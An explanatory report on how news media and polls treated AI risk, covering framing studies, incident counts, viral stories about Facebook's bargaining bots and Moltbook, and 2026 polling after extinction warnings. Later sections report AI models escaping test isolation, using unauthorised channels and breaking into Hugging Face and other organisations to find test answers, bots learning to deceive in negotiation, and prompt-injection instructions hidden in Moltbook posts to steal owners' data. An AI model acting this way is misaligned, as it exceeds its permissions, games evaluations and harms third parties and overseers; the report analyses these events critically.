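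The other study, Nguyen's *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, examined the grammar of AI stories. It found that 45.5% of articles about language models presented them as agents that do things, but only 8.8% explicitly described them as having minds, and none attributed feelings to them. Reporters seldom questioned this language. Only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject contained any denial that the model acts or thinks. Gebru and her co-authors argue that such language leads people to blame the program and forget the company. Nguyen's results show that the language they criticize is common, but mostly in its milder form.

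### More incidents, but a smaller share of the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tracks news reports of harm caused by AI in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor recorded an average of 92 incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025. However, the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

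Both statements can be true because the rest of the news about AI grew even faster. Suppose that AI had featured in 10,000 news events a month in 2022 and 50,000 a month in 2025. Then 92 incidents would have been 0.92% of the total in 2022, and 324 would have been 0.65% in 2025. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk by the OECD's team at an AI conference that January, described the share as stable. On either account, coverage of harm has not steadily grown as a share of AI news.

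According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software collects about 1,000 AI-related news events a day, each a cluster of articles about the same story. Language models then classify each event as an incident (AI led to actual harm), a hazard (it plausibly could), or neither. The OECD's total rose from about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entries dated from 10 November 2026 to about 19,565 when they dated from 2 December, an increase of nearly 30 a day. That rate includes hazards, so it is not comparable with the 324 incidents a month.

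The monitor counts events, so a scandal that makes front pages around the world counts once, and so does a short item about a local scam. Readers may therefore be right that frightening stories are everywhere, even while the share of incidents falls. The monitor also defines harm broadly, so its data can include both contested forecasts and frauds that courts have already punished. Recent incidents include 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas and the deletion by Anthropic's Claude of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later got back. One hazard is a German official's prediction that AI could cost the country 800,000 jobs over 15 years.

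Comparisons over time also need some care, because the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection in which human editors check each submission, also shows a rise, with smaller totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the database's totals at 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and describes the database as more reliable but skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that deepfake scams and delusions brought on by chatbots have been rising steadily in that database.

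Some of this growth must be real, since far more people now use AI and criminals have better tools. But both collections depend heavily on news reports. If an editor assigns two more reporters to AI, the number of recorded incidents can rise without any change in harm, and harm that no reporter hears about doesn't appear. The focus of coverage also shifts over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the reports into 14 themes and found that some took a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined.

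### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. An article might report a hospital's purchase of a new diagnostic program, quote the manufacturer on its accuracy, and end with a union's fear of job losses. In the British study it would count as a story about an industry product. Vicsek's coders would probably record that benefits dominated, and Allaham's team would record a societal risk. All three codings would be correct, yet they could be cited as evidence that the press is captured by industry, optimistic or worried.

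The findings also depend on which articles each study included. Vicsek and colleagues kept only articles in which AI was the central topic, while Allaham's team included any article that matched a keyword. In the team's six-country study, nine of the 40 keywords came from a collection of reports about AI failures, which may have tilted the sample towards bad news. The team could retrieve only 26% of the articles it found in one study and 17.5% in the other, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. Its results therefore describe free websites better than the subscription newspapers that the studies of tone examined.

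Classifying news stories by tone can group together very different claims about AI. A report that a chatbot gives bad legal advice and a warning that a later system could kill everyone are both negative, but they suggest nearly opposite things about how capable AI is. A researcher who counts them together can show that coverage has become more critical, but not that it has become more frightening.

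### What a count of articles leaves out

All the main studies count articles equally, regardless of how many people read them. McCombs and Shaw's study of agenda setting at least separated prominent stories from minor ones. A single interview with a researcher who expects human extinction could reach more people than a month of product news, but it would still count as one article.

The larger gap is in research on media other than written articles. The Columbia Journalism Review used a television news archive to show that American stations began running stories about chatbots almost daily in early 2023. The business channel CNBC ran the most, and among the cable news networks, CNN and Fox News mentioned ChatGPT more than MSNBC did. This suggests that television, too, treated AI largely as business news, but counting mentions doesn't show what presenters said about the danger. Podcasts and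 social media are even harder to study. Zhou and colleagues included videos and posts, but only about language models in health. JRC (2025), from the European Commission's research service, also looked beyond the mainstream press, comparing European coverage of generative AI in established outlets with coverage on websites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable.

Most of the research also concerns English-language or Western outlets. Researchers reported in the Daily Maverick (2025) that African news stories about AI rarely used the words "Africa" and "African" and relied heavily on Western voices and on technical and economic themes. They worried that governments reading such coverage might adopt AI without consulting the people it would affect.

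Both large counts of AI risks in news coverage stop in October 2024. The low figure for environmental risk predates much of the fight over data centres, and the figure for existential risk predates the warnings of September 2026, so either could be considerably higher now.

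## Viral stories about machines out of control

Two of the most widely shared stories about AI escaping human control were largely false. In 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots for inventing their own language. In early 2026, bots on a social network called Moltbook seemed to be plotting against humanity. But in July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers, which sounded no more plausible than the first two stories.

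### The chatbots that Facebook did not shut down

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook set out to build a chatbot that could bargain. They paid people to haggle by text over a few books, hats and balls, and collected 5,808 of these conversations. Each player saw a private list of what the items were worth, and players who failed to agree got nothing. A program trained to imitate the players wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers also had it practise against another bot and rewarded it for the points it won.

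That reward did not depend on grammar. When both bots kept learning, they drifted into strings of repeated English words. The researchers prevented this by freezing one bot, so that it kept writing like a person, and by training the other to imitate human dialogue after every four rounds of reward-based training. They mentioned the drift only briefly and gave more attention to their finding that the bots had "learnt to deceive" by pretending to want a worthless item so that they could later concede it.

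*How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own* (Sneha, 2017), published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traces what happened next. Facebook published a blog post about the research on 14 June and the paper two days later. In the post, Facebook already explained that training on humanlike language kept the program from developing its own. On 14 July, the design site Co.Design ran an article asking whether humans should stop AI from inventing languages. The article correctly reported that the researchers had gone back to English because they wanted bots that could talk to people. But it made a side issue the main subject and included an eerie excerpt from the bots' conversation that many later stories copied.

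The researchers changed the training because the bots had become useless for talking to people, but other writers then changed the reason. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quoted Co.Design's line that the researchers had noticed the new language and then "stopped it", which could suggest that the language had worried them. IFLScience reported nearly the opposite of what happened, saying that the AI was so good at its job that "the plug was pulled".

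Elon Musk had called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and quarrelled publicly with Mark Zuckerberg about it. On 29 July the site Inquisitr linked the chatbots to Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr's article, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS, so their readers got the fifth retelling of the paper. IANS also wrongly placed the experiment just after the quarrel, which made it seem to confirm Musk's fears.

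By the end of July, one headline about Facebook's chatbots read, "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), Britain's *Sun* asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July. *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) corrected the story on the technology site Gizmodo the same day. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that nobody had panicked and that the project was continuing, although the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots abandoned ordinary English. Reporters had therefore added the fear to a real decision to stop some experiments. McKay's correction wrongly described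 the project as an effort to build a "generative adversarial network", a different technique from the one in the paper.

The denials came while the worst headlines were still appearing, and by then an accurate account had been online for six weeks. Even so, Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) found people sharing the story again four years later, often with pictures of scary-looking robots.

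### Moltbook's plots against humanity

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for their owners, and many on the site ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a user's computer. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion, proposed a secret language and planned a "total purge" of humanity. Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which computers become more intelligent than people. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post calling for spaces that humans could not observe, and described the site as the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

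By 2 February Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, which had found the site's database open to anyone, put the number of human owners at about 17,000, an average of 88 agents each. The site set no limit on registrations and had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had got his own agent to register a million accounts, which would be most of the site's total if it counted them.

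These figures show that the membership was inflated, but not who wrote any particular post. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reports that he linked two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed a post that did not exist. According to Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post Karpathy shared.

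In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of 226,938 posts. Without human prompting, an OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so its posts should come at fairly even intervals. If its owner tells it to post right away, the intervals become uneven. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores close to 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1.

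Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by humans, and left the rest undecided. Li also traced six viral themes to the first agent that posted about each, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous. Before the site closed for 44 hours over its security failures, posts hostile to humans made up 0.43% of the total, a much smaller share than anyone who saw only the screenshots would have guessed. The share fell to 0.06% after the site reopened and owners had to log their agents in again.

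Timing is indirect evidence, though, because an owner can dictate what a scheduled agent posts, and a technical fault can make an agent post irregularly. Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method, but gives conflicting accounts of whether the human-operated or the scheduled agents came back first. The first agent to post against humans was in the undecided group. The best evidence that people were behind those posts is therefore that the posts declined after the shutdown, but they would also have declined if they were a passing joke.

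Later work supports Li's general picture. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched posts up to mid-March for ideas that spread from agent to agent. Several clusters of posts looked contagious, but one agent or a few had written nearly all the posts in each cluster, and it soon died out when those agents stopped.

The first corrections, from Stewart and Wiz, were public by 2 February, five days after the launch. MIT Technology Review's investigation was out by 8 February, and Li's analysis is dated 12 February. But later headlines did not always reflect these corrections, even at the same magazine. On 3 February Fortune (2026) reported that conversations about plotting human extinction appeared to be largely fake. Three days later it published Huamani's Associated Press story under a headline saying that agents "plot to overthrow humans", although Huamani explained in the story that nobody could verify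 who had written a post.

Some corrections were also misleading. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) cites a headline saying that Moltbook "threatens a 'total purge' of humanity" as an example of breathless coverage. The Live Science headline continues "but some experts say it's a hoax", which Kahn left out unless the site added it later. Business Today called the viral posts "human-written, not AI" in a headline, although only a few posts had been traced to a person.

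### What was real about Moltbook

Bots probably did write much of the site. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* cites the volume of posts as evidence, and reports that Scott Alexander connected his own agent and it wrote posts similar to the others. Language models learn from a lot of science fiction and many Reddit threads, so a bot on a forum for bots may well write like a rebellious robot without anyone asking it to. Batra told Kahn that the training data no doubt included coverage of his own 2017 experiment. The false story about Facebook may therefore have helped produce the posts behind the Moltbook story.

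Some safety researchers still found the posts worrying. Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* argues that the posts matched long-standing concerns about AI systems coordinating with one another and evading monitoring. It also concedes that it was not always clear whether an agent, a prankster or an owner's prompt was responsible, which makes its title too confident. The newsletter repeats a story about an agent that was told to save the environment and "allegedly" locked its owner out of every account. A reader asked whether there was convincing evidence for this.

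In *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026), Stewart said that AI scheming is real and deserves attention, but that Moltbook was "just not a very clean experiment" for observing it.

The security failures are much better established. Wiz's researchers could read private messages and alter any post on the site. OpenClaw agents read those posts and can act on their owners' computers, so an instruction hidden in a post could make an agent give away its owner's data. Kahn cites an analysis that found such instructions in 2.6% of posts, about six times the share Li found to be hostile to humans.

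This danger does not depend on what the agents "really" want. *Moltbook*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests asking what causes the bots' posts and what effects those posts have, rather than whether the bots mean what they write. By that standard, a harmless-looking post that steals a password matters more than a manifesto nobody acts on.

### The tests that reached real systems

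In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company did not name OpenAI as the source. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible. They had been taking a test of their hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

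The headlines described the same event but gave different impressions of the motive. It sounded like an escape in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), a rebellion in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and an accident in *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026).

The fullest company account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. It says that the models circumvented the controls isolating them, communicated through unauthorised channels and acted in ways "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". "Broke out" is therefore a fair summary. "By mistake" is true of the company, which did not intend the attack, but misleading about the models, which exploited a flaw to reach their goal. "Went rogue" is defensible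 if it means that the models broke the rules, but they were cheating on a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a revolt. The least accurate word was "rival" in FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI says AI model autonomously hacked rival's systems during internal test* (2026), since Hugging Face is mainly a place where other developers share their models.

If anything, the first headlines left out part of the problem. In August, OpenAI said that the models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble.

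OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to look through their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta confirmed its own incident in the following weeks, and Google confirmed one in September, the month of the extinction warnings.

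In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so "escape" would have been the wrong word. OpenAI described a similar error at an outside testing firm, where the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web domain.

In July, Anthropic blamed a configuration error, but in its September assessment it judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says that this contradicts the company's July account. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident that its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. A reporter who blamed the configuration error in July would have represented the company correctly but given readers an incomplete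 explanation.

### Four checks for the next viral story

Four questions separate the false stories from the confirmed ones.

| Question | Facebook's chatbots | Moltbook's plots | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prompted the system, and to do what? | Researchers had two bots divide some objects. | Often nobody knows. People wrote or staged some of the most famous posts. | Testers asked for hacking inside a closed test, but not for an attack on a real company. |
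| What was the system able to do? | Exchange messages and agree on a deal. | Write posts. Some agents could also act on their owners' computers. | Find and exploit flaws in real systems. |
| Does a log, the developer or a victim confirm the story? | The odd conversation was real, but the researchers denied the panic. | No. Humans could post as agents, so a post did not prove its own authorship. | Yes. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. |
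| What is in the original source? | An account of the drift from English and how to prevent it. | For three famous screenshots, two posts linked to marketers and one that did not exist. | Two companies' descriptions of a real break-in. |

A human prompt does not make an event fake, since testers had asked OpenAI's models to hack something. But an event is more informative if nobody asked for the alarming part. A manifesto that a bot wrote at its owner's request is very little evidence of what bots do unprompted, while a model's attack on a company nobody told it to attack is good evidence of how models can act without instructions.

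Confirmation from a developer is useful, but a developer may have reasons to play down a danger or, as some critics suspect, to exaggerate one. Evidence from someone else, or from before the dispute began, is better. The Facebook paper is stronger evidence than the later denials because the researchers wrote it before anyone had accused them of panicking. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI came forward. Anthropic has given METR, an outside organisation, access to its transcripts for an independent investigation.

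Sometimes nobody knows yet what caused the events in a viral story. For about a week in July, people who read Hugging Face's announcement knew there had been an intrusion but not that OpenAI's models were behind it. For most of Moltbook's posts, readers may never learn what part the agents' owners played, because no public record shows what the owners typed.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore real ones

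People who have fallen for a story about plotting bots might reasonably be slower to believe the next one. *On Moltbook*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes a theory that convincing fakes will eventually leave people unable to trust anything online. The post does not test this prediction.

After MIT Technology Review's investigation, at least one person publicly drew a lesson of this kind. Gaurav Sen, who runs the company InterviewReady, told his followers on X not to worry about AI taking over the world in a few years, because there was "no research basis for that opinion". Fake posts on Moltbook are no evidence against that forecast, which real posts would have done little to support. But Sen may have dismissed the forecast long before Moltbook existed.

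The Hugging Face incident made headlines in several countries and prompted new calls for curbs on AI, less than six months after reporters had learned that the best-known Moltbook posts were fake. It is unclear from the coverage whether readers believed it. A randomised experiment could test this by showing some participants an article debunking Moltbook and then asking all of them to judge two new stories, one true and one false. The results would show whether the debunking had taught people to doubt mainly the false story or had made them equally cynical about both.

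Both stories were about bots communicating in ways humans could not follow, so readers who learn the stories were false could easily, but wrongly, conclude that this never happens. Kahn notes that researchers have repeatedly seen agents develop their own signals when trained to cooperate, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had been communicating through channels they were not supposed to use.

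## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and public opinion

Polls that ask the same questions before and after a sudden burst of news can show whether attention changes belief. An exceptionally large burst of attention to extinction risk began on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Many Americans had already worried about AI for years, and there is little evidence that the warnings made many more of them worry.

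### From a resignation to a White House accord

Coxon, who was 27, had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* got the story as an exclusive before Coxon posted anything on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post's main claim, that AI developers sincerely think their work could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Coxon added that executives and senior researchers tone down this fear when speaking to the press but admit it in private.

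Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, publicly agreed. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling AI far more capable than people.

The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Forlini (2026) put the figure above 150 million on 10 September. These figures overstate the number of readers because X counts a view each time it shows the post to someone. A person who scrolls past it three times can add three views.

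Other figures are smaller but more informative, because they count people who sought out information. A *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times says that Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI got more than ten times its usual page views, a record for the article. Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold more copies that Wednesday than in a normal week.

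Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which President Trump rejected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing down. On 29 September the White House announced an accord under which leading AI companies made voluntary commitments.

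### Why this warning spread

Far better-known people had given Coxon's message before. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, by Lichtenberg's count. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his announcement got about a million views in two days and, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, more than 7 million in all. Coxon got roughly 20 times as many views as the higher of those two figures for Sharma.

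In the line quoted from Leike's post, Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", though Lichtenberg calls the post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" from several crises at once. Coxon specified who was in danger (everyone), by when (the end of the decade) and who could attest to it (the people doing the work), which makes the warning much easier to repeat to a friend. It also came with a resignation, which Kasperson and colleagues had singled out as the kind of event that leads people to infer a hidden danger.

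Coxon's own explanation, in a *Wired* interview quoted by Gizmodo, is "a question of timing", since AI models had recently broken out of several tests. This is plausible, because readers who had heard in July that OpenAI's models broke into another company could connect the forecast to a real event. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because an open letter signed in July, after the same break-in, drew much less attention than one researcher's post. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed the letter, which asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

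Lichtenberg gives more weight to the public's mood. Opinion had turned against the industry since the spring, largely over data centres, so Coxon was speaking to people who already distrusted AI companies. The documentary *The AI Doc* complicates this explanation. It came out in March 2026, just as opinion was turning, and its director, Daniel Roher, told the *Journal* that he had expected it to have a bigger impact. A film is harder to spread, though. It takes two hours to watch, and the people who choose to watch a documentary about AI risk are probably already interested in the subject.

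Some of the spread may have been luck. Lichtenberg points to research on information cascades, in which people copy what they see others do instead of relying on their own judgement. A post that reaches some threshold of attention early, perhaps because a few large accounts happened to share it, can spread widely while a similar one disappears. The *Journal*'s reporters found something similar in Miami, where a church worship leader told the pastor that the warnings felt "next level because it’s everywhere in the press now". Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether a warning is true.

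The open letters of 2023 spread less widely, but the public did not ignore AI that year. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported an Ipsos poll from May 2023, about seven weeks after the first letter, in which 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) includes a question, asked every year since 2021, about whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who felt more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The letters and Hinton's departure came between those two surveys, but ChatGPT, released shortly before the 2022 survey, was also spreading in those months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Still, if any recent burst of attention changed how Americans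 feel about AI, the one in 2023 is the more likely one.

### What people told pollsters afterwards

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's post. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% saw a moderate one. Many headlines gave the combined figure of 63%.

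The Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, for example, goes beyond the poll answers by using the word "fear". Someone who puts the chance at 5% and doesn't worry about it could honestly call the risk "moderate". The 17% who chose the strongest answer sound more certain than Hubinger, who put the chance above one in ten. It seems unlikely that one in six Americans has studied the question and reached a firmer conclusion than Hubinger. Many probably chose that answer to express alarm about AI.

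Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country and a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk. The share who thought destruction almost certain averaged 12% across the six countries. It was 17% in the United States, so it must have averaged about 11% in the other five, although the share of Americans who saw some danger was not unusual.

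The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 covered the results under the headline *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading globally"). One round of polling can't show that panic is spreading, since concern might have been just as high in August.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and pessimism about AI outweighed optimism, but there was hope for scientific advances. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for the *Economist* from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

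The highest figure came on 30 September, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 73% of respondents were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

### How the wording changes the level of fear

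The 61% from 2023 and the 63% and 73% from September 2026 come from three different questions, so they do not show a rise in fear. Two earlier polls show how much the question affects the result. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed for the magazine *The Argument* thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

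| What people agreed with | When | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten civilisation | May 2023 | 61% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 2023 | 46% |
| AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 27% (registered voters) |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 13–15 September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Released 30 September 2026 | 73% |

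The lowest figure is for the only question about whether extinction is likely. The others are about what AI could do, how big the risk is or how people feel about it. The word "concerned" is especially ambiguous. People may say they are concerned because they think extinction is probable, or because it would be terrible even if it is improbable. Others may say they are not concerned because they have more urgent worries. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9% to 16% in each country included AI or robots, while more than half picked nuclear war.

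Support for a pause is just as sensitive to the wording. Public First asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it because of the benefits to come. In the United States, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose continuing. Support for pausing ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Quinnipiac gave Americans four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted to slow down. The CBS poll also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

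These results are broadly consistent. A large majority wants AI companies to go more slowly, and many of those people will back a "pause" if they aren't offered a milder option. Citing the 48% as support for a complete halt would therefore be reading too much into it. Even the milder reading, that people want companies to slow down, is weakly supported among 2024 Trump voters, 44% of whom preferred a pause and 40% of whom preferred to continue. Nearly half of them also said that the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

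The wish to slow down also predated September. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults completed on 2 April, 48% wanted much more regulation of AI and 27% wanted somewhat more. Quinnipiac's finding that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards is higher than the figures in either YouGov survey, but Quinnipiac asked a different question, and the result probably surprised few people.

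### What changed, and when

Quinnipiac asked Americans both before and after 8 September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% said more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, after weeks of headlines about extinction, the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac described as little changed.

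If each poll reached about 1,000 people, the true change could range from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two, so a large rise is very unlikely. But the question is about daily life, and a person can become much more afraid of extinction while still finding a chatbot useful for recipes. Six months also passed between the polls, so opinion could have softened over the summer and then hardened again, with the two changes cancelling out.

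YouGov's question about the end of the human race is closer to the subject of the warnings. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with those from September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. It is unclear whether YouGov did the interviews before or after Coxon's post. Even if it did them afterward, the comparison covers more than three years, so the rise among liberals could also reflect earlier concerns.

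Pew's results suggest that most of the shift came before the warnings. In its June survey, three months earlier, 63% of liberal Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI, up from 45% in 2023. The share among conservative Republicans had fallen by 14 points. The questions differ, but both series show liberals growing much more worried over the same years.

| Repeated question | Earlier results | Latest result | After 8 September? |
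|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | No |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | No |
| Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race: liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | Unclear |
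| Concerned about AI ending the human race: conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | Unclear |

The second row comes from Gallup (2026) and the third from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). In Gallup's figures, Americans' opinion of AI improved over two years and then lost nearly all of that gain in one year, again before September. YouGov also found that concern about the end of the human race rose during 2025, when there was no comparable burst of warnings.

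The divide between liberals and conservatives is hard to explain with a simple theory of agenda setting, in which more coverage of a risk makes people worry about it more. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, right-leaning outlets raised existential risk more often than left-leaning ones did. Yet it was liberals who became more worried about extinction. Coverage may have changed since the study's last articles in October 2024, but party loyalty looks like a better explanation. Trump has championed the AI industry and opposed limits on it, and a president's supporters and opponents often divide over the positions he takes. Rutgers found a similar pattern in trust. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, and attitudes have since shifted along party lines.

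The left and right share some views on AI risk. In Politico's poll, 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including people who saw a significant or moderate risk raises the totals to 72% on the left and 61% on the right, an 11-point gap but a clear majority of both groups.

In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. Even a clear rise that week could not be attributed to Coxon alone, because a poll taken in late September measures the combined effect of several influences. The *Journal* describes a backlash that had been building for months, driven by data centres, job losses, surveillance cameras and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei's essay and Sanders's bill then added to the news, and *The AI Doc* was due on Netflix the following week.

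### Whether belief in extinction is a fringe view among experts

In the same report, the *Journal* called the view that AI will lead to human extinction "a fringe opinion among industry experts", without citing a survey. The statement is defensible if it means that few experts expect extinction, but misleading if readers take it to mean that few experts see a serious chance of it.

Coxon and Hubinger made the second kind of claim. Someone who gives extinction a 15% chance believes humanity will probably survive, which is not the view the *Journal* called fringe. That person may still reasonably consider a 15% chance of everyone dying an emergency. The *Journal* partly acknowledged this by adding that some experts who think AI could destroy humanity consider it a low-probability event.

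Surveys of researchers support this distinction. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% for some wordings and 10% for another. The typical researcher thought extinction unlikely, but a very large minority thought it about as likely as Hubinger's minimum. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and they answered in late 2023, long before AI models were breaking into real companies.

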